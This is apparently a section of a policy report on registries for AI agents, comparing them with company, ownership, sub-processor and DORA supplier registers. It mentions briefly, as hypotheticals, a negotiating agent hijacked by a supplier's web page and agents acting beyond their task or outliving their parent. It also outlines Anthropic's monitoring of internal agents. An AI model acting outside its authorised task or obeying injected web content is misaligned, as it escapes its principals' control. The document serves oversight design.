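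| Delegated task | 1 for the whole order, or 25 if each part has its own | All the work on the order | An action to the job it was for | Jobs in progress |
| Legal entity | 1 | All the entity's dealings, including unrelated ones | An action to somebody a court can reach | Responsible parties |

The best unit depends on what has gone wrong. If somebody types 400 instead of 40, the furniture company needs to stop the task. If an update makes negotiators read £120 as £1,200, the software firm needs to withdraw that version for every customer. If a supplier's web page hijacks one negotiator, the firm should stop that instance and leave the other 24 running. If nobody pays for the chairs, the supplier needs to know which legal entity owes the money.

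In the worked example, four negotiators had finished and been replaced, which left four instance entries out of date, but a task entry for the whole order would have stayed accurate. A task entry also matches the instruction the furniture company would give, which is to stop buying chairs. But the firm can't tell from the entry alone which copies are working on the order, so somebody still has to keep their addresses or issue credentials that work only for that task. And if an agent began ordering desks on its own initiative, no task entry would cover it.

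An entry for a legal entity is useful only if people can link an agent to it. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib criticise Argentina's bill on automated companies for leaving out this link. The bill would require such a company to put "Automatizada" in its name and to pay from its assets for harm its agents cause. But it includes no registry of keys and no disclosure of owners, so a victim might never find out which company's agents were involved.

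Operators can also reduce their count under any of these rules. If the firm had to pay a fee for each instance, it could have one negotiator deal with 20 suppliers in turn. If it had to register each task, it could enter "purchasing for customers" once and keep that entry for years. If it had to register each product, it could sell its three agents as one. Legislators would need to define how broad a task or product may be. A regulator comparing two firms' completeness figures would first have to check that both firms counted the same thing.

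A registry can combine these units. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 but can also be used to find maintenance records for its parts and information about other aircraft of the same type. An instance's entry could likewise link to its product version, its task and its principal. People could use such a registry to answer all four kinds of question, but it would need an entry for every instance.

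### What an entry for every instance would cost

Anthropic has published a figure that gives an idea of the numbers. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic hasn't published how long they last in the coverage of that figure, so the calculation needs an assumption. If N agents are running at any time and each lasts L minutes, the number of new entries in a day is

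N × 1,440 / L

If 30,000 agents are running at any given time and each lasts 10 minutes, a registry with one entry per agent would gain 4.32 million entries a day. It would gain 720,000 a day if each agent lasted an hour, and 43.2 million if each lasted one minute.

The number of decisions the agents made gives a rough check on their average life. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports more than a billion that month. If these all came from the same 30,000 running agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds. An average life of much less than a minute is therefore unlikely, since many agents would end before deciding anything, but the figure is equally consistent with ten minutes or an hour.

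Britain's company register holds somewhat more than 5 million companies. At 4.32 million entries a day, one platform at one company would pass that total on the second day. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty because most entries would describe agents that had already ended. Only 30,000 agents would be live at any moment, less than 1% of the number of companies on the register. Anthropic is also an unusually heavy user of agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in a study by Anthropic, software engineering accounted for close to half of the actions agents took with tools, while most other industries accounted for very few.

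Storage would be cheap. At a kilobyte per entry, a year of entries would come to about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Having people check the entries would cost far more. At one minute each, a day's 4.32 million entries would take 72,000 hours to check, or 9,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A curator can feasibly approve each record, as in AWS's registry, if the registry lists deployed systems, but not if it lists every instance.

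Anthropic's monitoring suggests that people can examine very few cases. Mint reports that software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a human. If each agent lasted ten minutes and left one transcript, people would see about one agent's transcript in 600,000. Anthropic also screens every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. This screening works on individual actions, so it doesn't require deciding where one agent ends and another begins. But it doesn't let anyone find and stop all the agents working on one order.

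### One full entry and many short ones

A possible compromise is to write one full entry for each task or parent agent and let software create short entries for the descendants. Of the nine fields in the sample entry for a negotiator, a short entry could leave out the principal, operator and task, which are in the full entry above it. Software can fill in the other six when it starts the agent: the entry number, parent, status, two times and address for stop orders.

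For the chairs, this would mean one full entry and 24 short ones. The number of entries would stay the same, but a person would have to check only the full one. If Anthropic's agents also worked in groups of 25, its 4.32 million daily entries would include 172,800 full ones. At a minute each, checking those would take 360 people instead of 9,000. That is still too many for most purposes, so reviewers would have to check a sample. The firm could still stop a single negotiator or the northern branch, since the short entries would contain addresses and parents.

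The compromise hides any difference between a descendant and the entry above it. Suppose the northern regional agent tells its negotiators that they may offer £140 a chair for delivery by Friday. Anyone who looked up those negotiators would see the purchasing agent's limit of £120. The software could easily copy each parent's instructions into the short entry, which would help an investigator afterwards, but nobody would read most of them at the time. Some problems don't show up in any one entry. Twenty-four short entries could all look normal while the negotiators together committed the company to far too many chairs. According to Mint, Anthropic designed part of its monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

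Inherited details can also be wrong. If a negotiator hires another company's delivery agent, a short entry for that agent would list the software firm as its operator, so a stop order would go to a firm that couldn't carry it out.

A sensible rule would therefore require a full entry whenever a descendant starts its own subagents, gets permissions that the entry above it doesn't cover, or belongs to a different operator. The four regional agents would then need full entries, making five full and 20 short. An agent that outlives its parent should get a full entry too. Otherwise, a manager who saw the purchasing agent's entry change to "ended" might reasonably assume that the order was over, while an orphaned negotiator listed only in a short entry beneath it was still buying chairs.

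## Do those who must register tell the truth? Company and ownership registers

Operators will have to supply most of the facts in a registry of AI agents, whatever it counts as one agent, and some will have reasons to leave things out. Companies have long reported on themselves to public authorities, and researchers have checked some of their filings.

| Record | Who files it | What it should show | Who can read it |
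|---|---|---|---|
| UK company register | The company, or somebody filing for it | Directors, registered office, accounts | Anyone |
| UK register of people with significant control | The company | The people who really own or control it | Anyone |
| Exhibit 21 (US) | A listed company, with its annual report | Its significant subsidiaries and where they are incorporated | Anyone |
| Form 5471 (US) | A taxpayer that controls foreign companies | Each such company, with its accounts | The tax authority |

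A British company doesn't exist until it is registered, so the company register can contain errors about companies but can't omit one. The British evidence is therefore mostly about whether entries are correct. The American evidence is about whether the list is complete, because a subsidiary exists whether or not its parent lists it in Exhibit 21. A negotiating agent likewise runs whether or not it has an entry in a registry.

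### Britain's register when nobody checked it

For years Companies House, the British registrar, had no power to verify what companies told it. Its register listed directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). Firms that set up companies for clients had to check who those clients were, but Companies House had no such duty for the 40% of new companies it handled directly.

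In 2016, the UK added a public register of people with significant control, or PSCs. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that a PSC may hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions in some other way. The company itself reports who its PSCs are. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government's view was that outsiders would check the register, and that "many eyes" would find the errors.

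Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, tested this in 2018. With volunteers from DataKind UK, it analysed more than 10 million company records and compared them with other data, such as lists of politicians and disqualified directors. It found that 87% of the companies covered by the rules, about 3.6 million, had named at least one PSC. Companies House put non-compliance at around 1.5%, but that figure mainly counted companies that had filed nothing, so a company that filed a false name would have counted as compliant.

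The analysis turned up several kinds of suspicious filing:

- 335,010 companies said they had no PSC. This is lawful if, say, five people own 20% each, but companies didn't have to give any evidence.
- 10,150 named a foreign company as their controller although it wasn't registered in any of the countries whose stock exchanges qualified it for this.
- More than 9,000 had an owner who controlled over 100 companies, which suggests that some of these owners were nominees, people lending their names to the real owner.
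- 328 belonged to circular structures, in which companies appeared to control themselves.

None of these filings proves that anyone lied. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 registered companies said they had no person with significant control, and a man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion was the director of 761 of them. But a cabinet minister's property company made the same declaration, although he and his wife each held more than 25% of it. His spokesman blamed an accountant's mistake. Companies House accepted both kinds of filing without question, and a reader of the register couldn't have told them apart.

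A bad entry also affected the companies beneath it. The rules let a company name another British company as its controller, so readers must look up that company's entry to find a person. Global Witness found another 46,042 companies whose chain of control ended at a company claiming to have no PSC. A registry of agents that relied on parent fields would have the same weakness. If the northern regional agent's entry named the wrong principal, anyone tracing its five negotiators would end up at the wrong company.

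Global Witness repeated the exercise a year later and counted 336,224 companies claiming to have no owner, slightly more than before. The number in circular structures had risen from 328 to 487, while the number naming a foreign company had fallen to 8,872. At one London address, children under two apparently controlled companies and had the right to appoint directors. Public scrutiny had found the errors, but most had not been corrected. Global Witness' *UK government's no questions asked approach to companies* blamed the registrar's lack of powers and resources to ask questions. The government's statutory review, BEIS's *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019), recommended keeping the register.

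*Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (Jofre and Knobel, 2025) shows that the problems remained in June 2024. Of 6.1 million active entities, 1.2 million (20%) had no individual owner on record, and most of those had no ownership record at all. Some were breaking the law and others were exempt, but the data didn't show which were which. One person appeared as the owner of 1,296 entities and had links to a business that sells ready-made dormant companies.

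In the strangest case, a single company listed 41 owners, each claiming between 25% and 50% of the votes. Even at 25% each, that makes

41 × 25% = 1,025%

of the votes. A few lines of software could have rejected the filing. Companies House had already fixed some mistakes of this kind. After Global Witness found a PSC whose date of birth was in the future, the registrar's new form for setting up a company prompted users about ages and offered menus in place of free text. But as Jofre and Knobel point out, checks on one record at a time find only errors within that record. If several companies file the same lie, their entries will agree with each other.

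### What identity checks have changed since November 2025

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 moved Companies House from storing the information it received towards checking it. The first new powers took effect in March 2024. By May 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption, Companies House had removed 73,000 documents for setting up companies and 260,000 addresses from the register, of which 145,000 were companies' registered offices and the rest were officers' addresses. It suspected that people had used all of these documents and addresses without consent.

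Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025, and Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) describes how they work. Directors must verify their identities before their company can be formed, and PSCs must do so within 14 days of incorporation. Existing directors had to verify by the time of the company's next annual confirmation statement, which spread the work over 12 months. People can verify free of charge through a government website or use an authorised agent, such as an accountant.

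A year later, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements and another 11.4% were in the compliance or enforcement process, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 82.94% of those on the register, which implies that about 2.5 million of 14.7 million remained unverified. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* adds that appointments are roles, and one person may hold several.

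The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, or about one for every 160 verified appointments, and uncovered 14,000 inaccurate addresses for PSCs. These results are direct evidence that verification improved the register, but they are little help in estimating how many errors remain, because an identity check confirms that a person is who they claim to be, not that they own the company. A nominee with a valid passport can pass the check, so the register may still list nearly as many false owners as before, even if it lists far fewer invented people.

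The people who took longest to verify their identity may matter most, because Spotlight on Corruption expects that most of those who verified early were honest. Through a freedom of information request, it found that Companies House sent businesses 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November 2025 and May 2026, and that 183,000 people with significant control were in default in May. It also lists groups the checks don't yet cover, including limited partnerships and the officers of companies that control other companies. A further check, on anyone who files a document for a company, was due by spring 2026, but Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks* reports that the registrar postponed it until at least November.

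Penalties have so far been small. Courts have convicted 131 people or companies of failing to file confirmation statements in cases where an unverified identity made the offence worse, and fined them £32,745 in total, or about £250 each. The first three directors convicted of identity verification offences in cases brought by the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates company misconduct, were fined between £80 and £307. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that the largest fine went to a director who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague keep acting. Directors who can be fined for a colleague's failure to verify have a reason to check on each other.

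Outsiders have less reason to check whether a director has verified their identity. Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026) explains that a director's acts don't generally become invalid because the director hasn't verified. This protects a supplier who signs a contract in good faith, but it also means that the supplier loses nothing by not checking. Hadfield's duty to check an agent's registration is meant to close that gap. Companies House plans to put notes on the public register beside the names of people who miss the verification deadline, which would at least make the register worth checking.

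### The subsidiaries that American companies leave out

A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, and it can have subsidiaries of its own. The list of subsidiaries that a publicly traded American company publishes each year is therefore the closest thing in company law to a list of an agent's descendants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires this list as Exhibit 21 of the annual report. The company must name every "significant" subsidiary, roughly one that accounts for more than 10% of the group's assets or income, and say where it is incorporated. It can leave out the others only if together they account for less than 10%.

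Usually nobody can tell what is missing from such a list. *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues, 2020) compares the public exhibits for 2006 to 2015 with confidential tax forms. US companies must file a Form 5471 with the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for each foreign company they control. IRS employees made the comparison on the agency's own computers.

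An earlier draft explains the method in detail. For each firm, year and country, the researchers asked two questions:

1. Does the tax form show a subsidiary in this country large enough that the firm should have listed it?
2. Does Exhibit 21 mention any subsidiary in this country?

A "yes" followed by a "no" counted as an omission. The researchers couldn't compare individual subsidiaries because the two lists shared no identifiers and the same company's name sometimes differed slightly between them. A firm that listed only one of its three large subsidiaries in Bermuda would therefore not have been counted as omitting any.

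In the published paper, Dyreng and colleagues found that most firms complied and that omissions were rare. Firms were more likely to omit a subsidiary if it was in a tax haven or if the firm got more media attention. The researchers describe their estimate as a lower bound because Form 5471 covers only corporations, while Exhibit 21 should also include partnerships and other kinds of subsidiary.

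*Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for 2005 to 2013. The draft was marked preliminary, so its figures are less reliable than the published findings. Firms omitted a significant subsidiary in about 0.6% of the combinations of firm, country and year. The rate was 1.56% for tax havens, about five times the 0.31% elsewhere. After accounting for other differences between firms and countries, the draft still found that being in a tax haven roughly doubled the average chance of omission. Firms that used one of the four biggest auditors were less likely to omit a subsidiary.

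The draft sometimes describes the rate as a share of all the combinations it studied, and sometimes as a share of those in which the firm should have listed something, so these figures do not establish that disclosure was 99.4% complete. If many of the combinations involved only small subsidiaries, the share of significant ones missing would be higher. The pattern of omissions is more informative than the rate, because even these large, audited companies left gaps that clustered in the places a curious reader would most want to know about. The draft cites an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which found that about half of the companies in Britain's FTSE 100 index had failed to disclose some of their subsidiaries.

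The same companies file both American lists, so honesty alone can't explain why one is fuller. The penalties for omissions are very different. According to the draft, a missing Form 5471 can bring a fine of $10,000 per subsidiary per year, and a further $10,000 a month if the firm still hasn't filed 90 days after the IRS notifies it. The firm's whole tax return also stays open to audit. The researchers knew of no firm that the SEC had ever fined for leaving a significant subsidiary out of Exhibit 21, although it had written to firms about the exhibit nearly 200 times.

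Secrecy also matters, because a firm that reports a Cayman Islands subsidiary to the IRS on a confidential form doesn't risk a newspaper story. Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *Majority of Publicly Traded U.S. Multinational Firms Use Tax Havens* notes that the IRS already knew about the missing subsidiaries, so firms appear to have been worried about bad publicity. The study can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the fines, but it gives some support to letting a regulator inspect an operator's private inventory instead of requiring a public list. An operator might record an embarrassing task in a file that only a regulator can read but omit it from a list that its customers can read.

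Firms can also leave out a lot without breaking any rule. For 2015, Citigroup reported 21 offshore subsidiaries in its public list for the SEC and 140 to the Federal Reserve, which regulates banks and asks for a broader list. Bank of America reported 21 and 109. Citizens for Tax Justice, a campaign group that compared the figures, found wide differences at 27 financial firms. The 10% threshold probably accounts for far more of the missing subsidiaries than dishonesty does.

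A similar threshold for agents would have to take account of what an agent can start as well as what it spends. Suppose a law required entries only for agents responsible for more than 10% of an order's spending, and the 20 negotiators each spent 5%. None of them would need an entry. If the law also included the rule that everything left out must add up to less than 10%, the software firm could omit only one negotiator, because a second would bring the total to 10%. But the four regional agents would never need entries under either rule, because they spend nothing themselves, even though they are the ones that can start more negotiators.

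### An international standard and a second record from banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to ensure that information about companies' beneficial owners is adequate, accurate and up to date. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, however many other companies stand in between. Information is adequate if it identifies that person and explains how they exercise control. It is accurate if somebody has verified it against reliable, independent evidence, and up to date if it is updated within a reasonable time after the facts change, such as a month.

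For agents, "accurate" corresponds to correctness, "up to date" to a short update delay, and "adequate" to having enough fields. None of the three requires a search for companies missing from the register, since a registrar already knows which companies it has registered. A standard for agents copied from the FATF's would therefore also have to require the operator to look for agents with no entry.

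The FATF recommends that countries set the ownership threshold no higher than 25%. Campaigners want it lower, and the Tax Justice Network would abolish it. Critics say that would burden companies with more paperwork. Jofre and Knobel, one of whom works for the network, report its reply that companies have to do most of this work anyway. If Mary owns 40% of a company, the company still has to trace the other 60% to find out whether anyone else holds more than 25%, or whether Mary holds more through another company. Likewise, the software firm has to know about every agent before it can decide which are too minor to list.

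Discrepancy reporting is one way to check accuracy. A bank that opens an account for a company has its own legal reasons to know its customers, so it makes its own enquiries about who owns the company. If the answer differs from the public register, the bank reports the difference to the registrar, which can ask the company to explain or correct its entry. This gives the registrar a second record that it didn't have to compile.

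This works best if the bank has its own evidence. If it only asks the company, a careful liar will give it the same false name that is on the register. Jofre and Knobel say that checks such as discrepancy reports catch contradictions but can miss a coordinated falsehood. They also suggest looking for unusual patterns across the whole register, such as one person owning hundreds of companies. Such a pattern is a reason to investigate, but it sometimes has an innocent explanation.

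For agents, the most useful discrepancy reports would come from cloud providers and companies that sell access to models, which could report when they served more agents than the firm's registry listed. But a provider would have to be able to tell agents apart, and the firm could run some of them on another company's model. A supplier could also report discrepancies such as an agent claiming to act for a different principal from the one in its entry.

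### How the EU and the US narrowed their ownership registers

Global Witness could find circular ownership only because anyone could download the whole British register. People who can look up only one company at a time have little chance of spotting it. Outside checking became harder in the European Union in November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about Luxembourg's ownership register, struck down the EU rule that gave the general public access. The court found that this access intruded on owners' privacy and personal data more than was strictly necessary. It accepted that journalists and anti-money-laundering groups could have a legitimate interest in the information, and the EU later wrote access for them into law.

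The ruling didn't bind the UK, which had left the EU. The UK deals with the most dangerous cases individually. By March 2018, it had allowed 199 people with significant control (PSCs) to keep their details off the public register because they faced a serious risk of violence or intimidation.

A public registry of agents in the EU would probably face a similar challenge if its entries named private individuals and described what their agents did for them. Its designers could limit access to people with a good reason, as the EU now does for company owners, or put the names in escrow, as Hadfield and colleagues suggest for agents. Either would protect privacy but would prevent the kind of bulk analysis that exposed the problems in Britain.

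The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies in the United States to name their owners in a confidential filing to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. In March 2025, the agency issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, and so most of the companies the Act was written to reach. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. Somebody who wanted to hide behind a shell company could form one in an American state without reporting its owner. Congress did not repeal the Act, so the agency could reverse the exemption with another rule.

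### Which measures made filings more accurate

Britain's strongest measure was to require identity verification for things companies needed to do. A company can't file its confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities, and nobody can form a new company without verifying theirs. Compliance reached about 88% within a year, although the average fine was lower than many accountants' bills. The equivalent for agents would be software that won't start an agent, or give it passwords, until the agent is registered. That would be much more effective than asking the firm to file a form afterwards.

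Shared identifiers also help. In 2018, Global Witness often couldn't tell whether two PSCs with the same name and month of birth were one person. Jofre and Knobel had to remove duplicates before counting, which cut the number of entities by 10% and the number of people by 5%. Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register* recommends giving people unique identifiers for this reason, and Companies House now issues a personal code to everyone it verifies. The American researchers could have compared individual subsidiaries, rather than only countries, if both lists had used the same identification numbers.

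The evidence on disclosure without verification is mixed. In June 2017, the UK extended its ownership rules to Scottish limited partnerships, which had featured in several money-laundering scandals. By the last quarter of that year, new registrations were 80% below their peak at the end of 2015. Global Witness attributes the fall to the rules. The rules probably deterred some people, but registrations peaked 18 months before they took effect, so other causes may have contributed. Some owners may also have switched to another kind of company. Of the partnerships on the register, 35% said they hadn't finished identifying their owners.

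The effect of penalties is harder to judge. The contrast between the IRS and the SEC suggests that large penalties work, but the two agencies also treat secrecy differently. Britain introduced the fines and the checks at the same time, so nobody can yet say how much the fines contributed.

### Why agents are a harder case in some ways and an easier one in others

Companies House needed a year to verify 12.18 million appointments. Anthropic alone would start that many agents on its internal platform in under three days, at the rate worked out earlier of 4.32 million a day if each lasts ten minutes. British companies have 28 days to report a change in who controls them. In that time, thousands of negotiating agents lasting a few minutes each could run one after another. A registrar who took the same approach to agents would therefore be verifying agents that no longer existed.

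The rule that did most to improve the British register works because a company is a legal creation, and the state can refuse to create it. But somebody can create an agent on their own computer even if a registrar refuses to register it, and suspending its registration later would only restrict its dealings with others.

Some facts about an agent are easier to record accurately than facts about a company. A company's filings pass through people, who may be careless, embarrassed or paid to lie. Software can record an agent's parent and starting time when the agent starts, before anybody has a reason to change them, and the operator can compare the entry with its logs. The experience of company registers is most relevant to the fields that somebody has to write, above all the task and the principal. An identity check could confirm that the furniture company exists and that a real director approved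 the purchasing agent, but not whether "buy office chairs" was a true description of the job.

The British system also relies on being able to punish a person. When a director kept acting without verifying her identity, a court could fine both her and the colleague who let her do it. If a regional agent starts an unlisted negotiator, a court can fine only the people behind the agent, who may not have known what it was doing. The fine would still give the software firm's directors a reason to buy better controls, provided it was well above £307.

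## Can a list follow a chain of delegation? Sub-processor and supplier registers

The subsidiaries in Exhibit 21 all belong to one group, so the parent company can order them to report. A chain of agents may run through companies linked only by contract, and the last company may never have heard of the first. European law already requires two kinds of record that have to cross company boundaries. One covers companies that handle personal data for others, and the other covers the technology suppliers of banks, insurers and other financial firms.

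### What Article 28 of the GDPR requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is a company that the processor brings in to help. If the furniture company hires a payroll firm, and the payroll firm stores the salary records with a cloud company, the furniture company is the controller, the payroll firm is the processor and the cloud company is the sub-processor.

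Article 28 sets out what the payroll firm must do to bring in the cloud company:

1. It needs the furniture company's written authorisation first. A specific authorisation covers one named sub-processor, while a general authorisation lets the payroll firm choose its own.
2. Under a general authorisation, it must announce any sub-processor that it intends to add or replace, so that the furniture company has a chance to object.
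3. Its contract with the cloud company must impose the same data protection duties that it owes the furniture company.
4. If the cloud company fails in those duties, the payroll firm remains fully liable to the furniture company.

The liability rule gives the payroll firm a reason to choose sub-processors carefully even if nobody reads its announcements. The right to object is limited because Article 28 sets no notice period and doesn't specify what happens after an objection. Contracts settle both, and a small customer may have to either accept the new sub-processor or leave.

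Each of these steps involves two neighbours in the chain. If the cloud company hires a maintenance firm, it tells the payroll firm, and the furniture company finds out only if the payroll firm tells it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy authorities. Denmark's authority asked the Board how far down the chain a controller's duties reach, and the Board answered in October 2024 with Opinion 22/2024.

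The Board said that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor down the chain readily available at all times, however low the risk. Processors should supply these details without waiting for a request, and keep them up to date. The Board reasoned that a controller needs this information to keep control of the data, especially after a breach, and to answer people who ask what has happened to their data. The law firm Freshfields adds that the controller also needs a description of what each sub-processor does, with a clear division of responsibilities if there are several.

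The controller must know who is in the chain, whatever the risk. It must also check that every sub-processor can meet its obligations, although the risk may affect how thorough the check has to be, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The parties can agree on the format in which the processor supplies the sub-processors' details, according to Hogan Lovells, so a web page or a data feed could be enough.

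Even names and addresses add up quickly. HSF Kramer, another law firm, thinks the opinion appears to place significant extra burdens on controllers. If a company has 20 processors, each of those has 10 sub-processors, and each of those has 5 more, the company needs

20 + 200 + 1,000 = 1,220

sets of details, with a description of the work for each. Many would be duplicates, since the same few cloud companies would keep turning up, but somebody still has to find out which.

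Many processors list their sub-processors on a website and email changes to customers who sign up. Article 28 doesn't require them to publish this list, file it with an authority or compare it with a second record, such as their invoices, so a customer can't easily tell when a sub-processor is missing. Under a general authorisation, a processor can usually go ahead if nobody objects, even if no customer has read the notice. Financial supervisors can see more of the errors in such lists, because they collect them from thousands of firms and run checks on them.

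### The register of technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Each firm must keep a "register of information" on its IT contracts and submit it to its national supervisor, which passes it on to the European authorities.

The register follows the chain by giving each supplier a rank. According to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*, a guide to the rules, ranks start at 1 and a lower number means the supplier is closer to the financial firm. A bank's payment software company might have rank 1, the cloud company that hosts the software rank 2, and the owner of the data centre rank 3. The EDPB asks for everyone in the chain, but under DORA, firms must list only the subcontractors that support a critical or important function, or a material part of one, according to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from the Austrian financial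 supervisor.

Ranks alone wouldn't be enough to rebuild the tree of agents buying chairs, because all 20 negotiators would have rank 3, whichever regional agent had started them. DORA's form for supply chains also has a field for the recipient of each subcontracted service, which serves as a parent field.

In 2024, the three European authorities that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets held a trial with about 1,000 financial firms, collecting registers in July and August and returning comments in October and November. EBA (2024), a summary from the European Banking Authority, reports that 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data quality checks and that half of the others failed fewer than five.

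This is a harsh way to score a register, because a bank with 500 correct entries and one missing code would fail. The 6.5% is therefore much lower than the share of entries that were right. The checks were lenient in one respect. They couldn't detect a supplier that the bank had left out of the file, so the trial produced evidence about correctness but very little about completeness.

The authorities told firms to put data quality ahead of completeness if they had to choose. This made sense for finding suppliers that many firms depend on, because the authorities can't match entries across firms without proper identifiers. It would be bad advice for a registry used to stop agents, because an entry with the wrong task and no start time would still get a stop order to a negotiator if the address was right.

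### Why the registers failed their checks

Identifiers caused much of the trouble. Each supplier in the register needs a recognised code, usually a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for an organisation. AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), a position paper by a trade association for banks and other financial firms, points out that the register requires LEIs but suppliers have no general duty to hold one. Banks had to persuade suppliers to get a code, and suppliers outside the EU couldn't use the European company number instead. AFME's members would like less paperwork, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulties, but the design fault is real, because the rules made banks responsible for reporting a code that only the supplier could obtain.

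Other faults were more trivial. Firms had to repeat a contract's identifier on several sheets, and guidance on this was poor. Some files failed because of capital letters. The error messages were often too vague to show what was wrong, and the authorities had published their rules in a format that required special software to read.

The first official collection took place in spring 2025. EBA's *Observations from testing of RoI reporting to the ESAs* (2025) reports that national supervisors again found problems when they tested the transfer of data to the European authorities beforehand, and that firms often had to resubmit. The Dutch central bank (DNB) warned in *Submission DORA information register* (2025) that registers would be rejected if firms skipped basic steps. AFME reports that national supervisors interpreted the same checks differently and wanted different file formats, so a group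 with firms in several countries had to convert its registers more than once. Some supervisors rejected a file before they had finished reviewing it, so a firm could fix one error and then learn of another.

The registers were still good enough to use. On 18 November 2025, the European authorities named 19 critical technology suppliers, which they now oversee directly. EBA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that the authorities chose these suppliers using data from the registers. They can identify a large supplier even if some registers omit it. If 500 banks use one cloud company and 50 of them leave it out, it still appears in 450 registers. But a supervisor trying to warn every bank that used the company would miss those 50. Stopping agents is like sending that warning, because every missing entry matters.

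For the 2026 collection, the EBA added a second round of checks. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* explains that firms had to file in March, as before, and that the EBA would then check whether the contents made sense. It gives two examples of entries the new checks would catch: "9999999DUMMY99999999" as the code for a supplier's parent company, and "not applicable" as a supplier's name. The first has the right number of characters for an LEI. A strict format rule may have produced some of the bad content, since firms that can't get a real code but can't file without one have an obvious reason to make one up.

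The trial's pass rate can't be compared directly with later years. In Germany, a register counts as filed only once it has passed the European authorities' checks, according to a notice from BVI, the German fund industry's association. A pass rate of 100% under that rule would mean only that firms kept resubmitting until they passed. Errors evidently continued, since the AFM, the Dutch markets supervisor, reviewed the registers it received in 2026 and published the most common mistakes and their solutions in its *Q&A DORA register of information* (2026).

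Supervisors also have an interest in saying that the registers help, but some of their accounts are specific. According to GRC Report's *Austria’s FMA & OeNB Point to Early Gains One Year Into DORA*, Austrian authorities say the registers let them assess more quickly whether an incident could affect the wider financial system. Nearly two-thirds of the incidents involved outside technology suppliers. The need for such information is also growing. Tuominen (2026), in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks*, puts cloud services at 17% of banks' technology budgets in 2025, up from about 4% in 2021. Tuominen, who sits on the European Central Bank's supervisory board, expects subcontracting to be a key concern for the new oversight of critical suppliers.

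The supervisors' copy goes out of date between filings. The registers filed in March 2026 showed contracts as they stood on 31 December 2025. If a firm next files at the end of March 2027, its supervisor will by then be relying on information 15 months old. That is tolerable for contracts that last for years, but an order for chairs that started and finished in one afternoon in June would never appear in the supervisor's copy.

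### Authorising subagents in advance

Article 28 applies to organisations, so it would have little bearing on most of the 25 agents in the furniture example. When the purchasing agent starts a regional agent on the software firm's own computers, no new company is involved, so the firm has nobody to announce. But the choice between specific and general authorisation applies well to agents.

Under specific authorisation, the furniture company would approve each subagent before it started. At a minute each, approving the first 24 would take 24 minutes. If 10 negotiators were then replaced every minute, each minute would add ten minutes of approval work. Specific authorisation is therefore practical only for a few subagents that could do a lot of damage, such as one with permission to sign a lease.

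Under general authorisation, the furniture company would approve a kind of subagent once and let software decide whether each new one fits. For the chairs, the terms might be:

- The purchasing agent may have up to 24 descendants running at once on the software firm's computers.
- They may negotiate with furniture suppliers and offer at most £120 a chair.
- They may hire agents only from two named delivery companies.
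- Every descendant must obey stop orders from the furniture company and pass these terms on to any agent it starts or hires.

The last term copies the third step of Article 28, which imposes the same duties on each sub-processor in the chain. The effect of the other terms depends largely on how tightly the furniture company writes them. Authorising "any subagents needed to complete the purchase" would nominally be general authorisation, but it would give the company no control in practice.

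A notice period can't work for individual subagents. If the contract gives the furniture company 30 days to object, a plausible period for a new sub-processor, a negotiator that runs for five minutes would have to wait 8,640 times that long before starting. A one-minute period would still slow down the work, and nobody could read the notice, think about it and object in that time. Giving notice afterwards would leave the furniture company with a record of the negotiator but no chance to object.

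The notice has to apply to changes to the terms instead. Thirty days is reasonable if the software firm wants to add a third delivery company, raise the price limit or let negotiators start subagents of their own. These changes should be rare enough for a person to consider each one. If both delivery companies suddenly stop taking orders, though, the furniture company won't want to wait a month for a third, so it should approve a reserve in advance.

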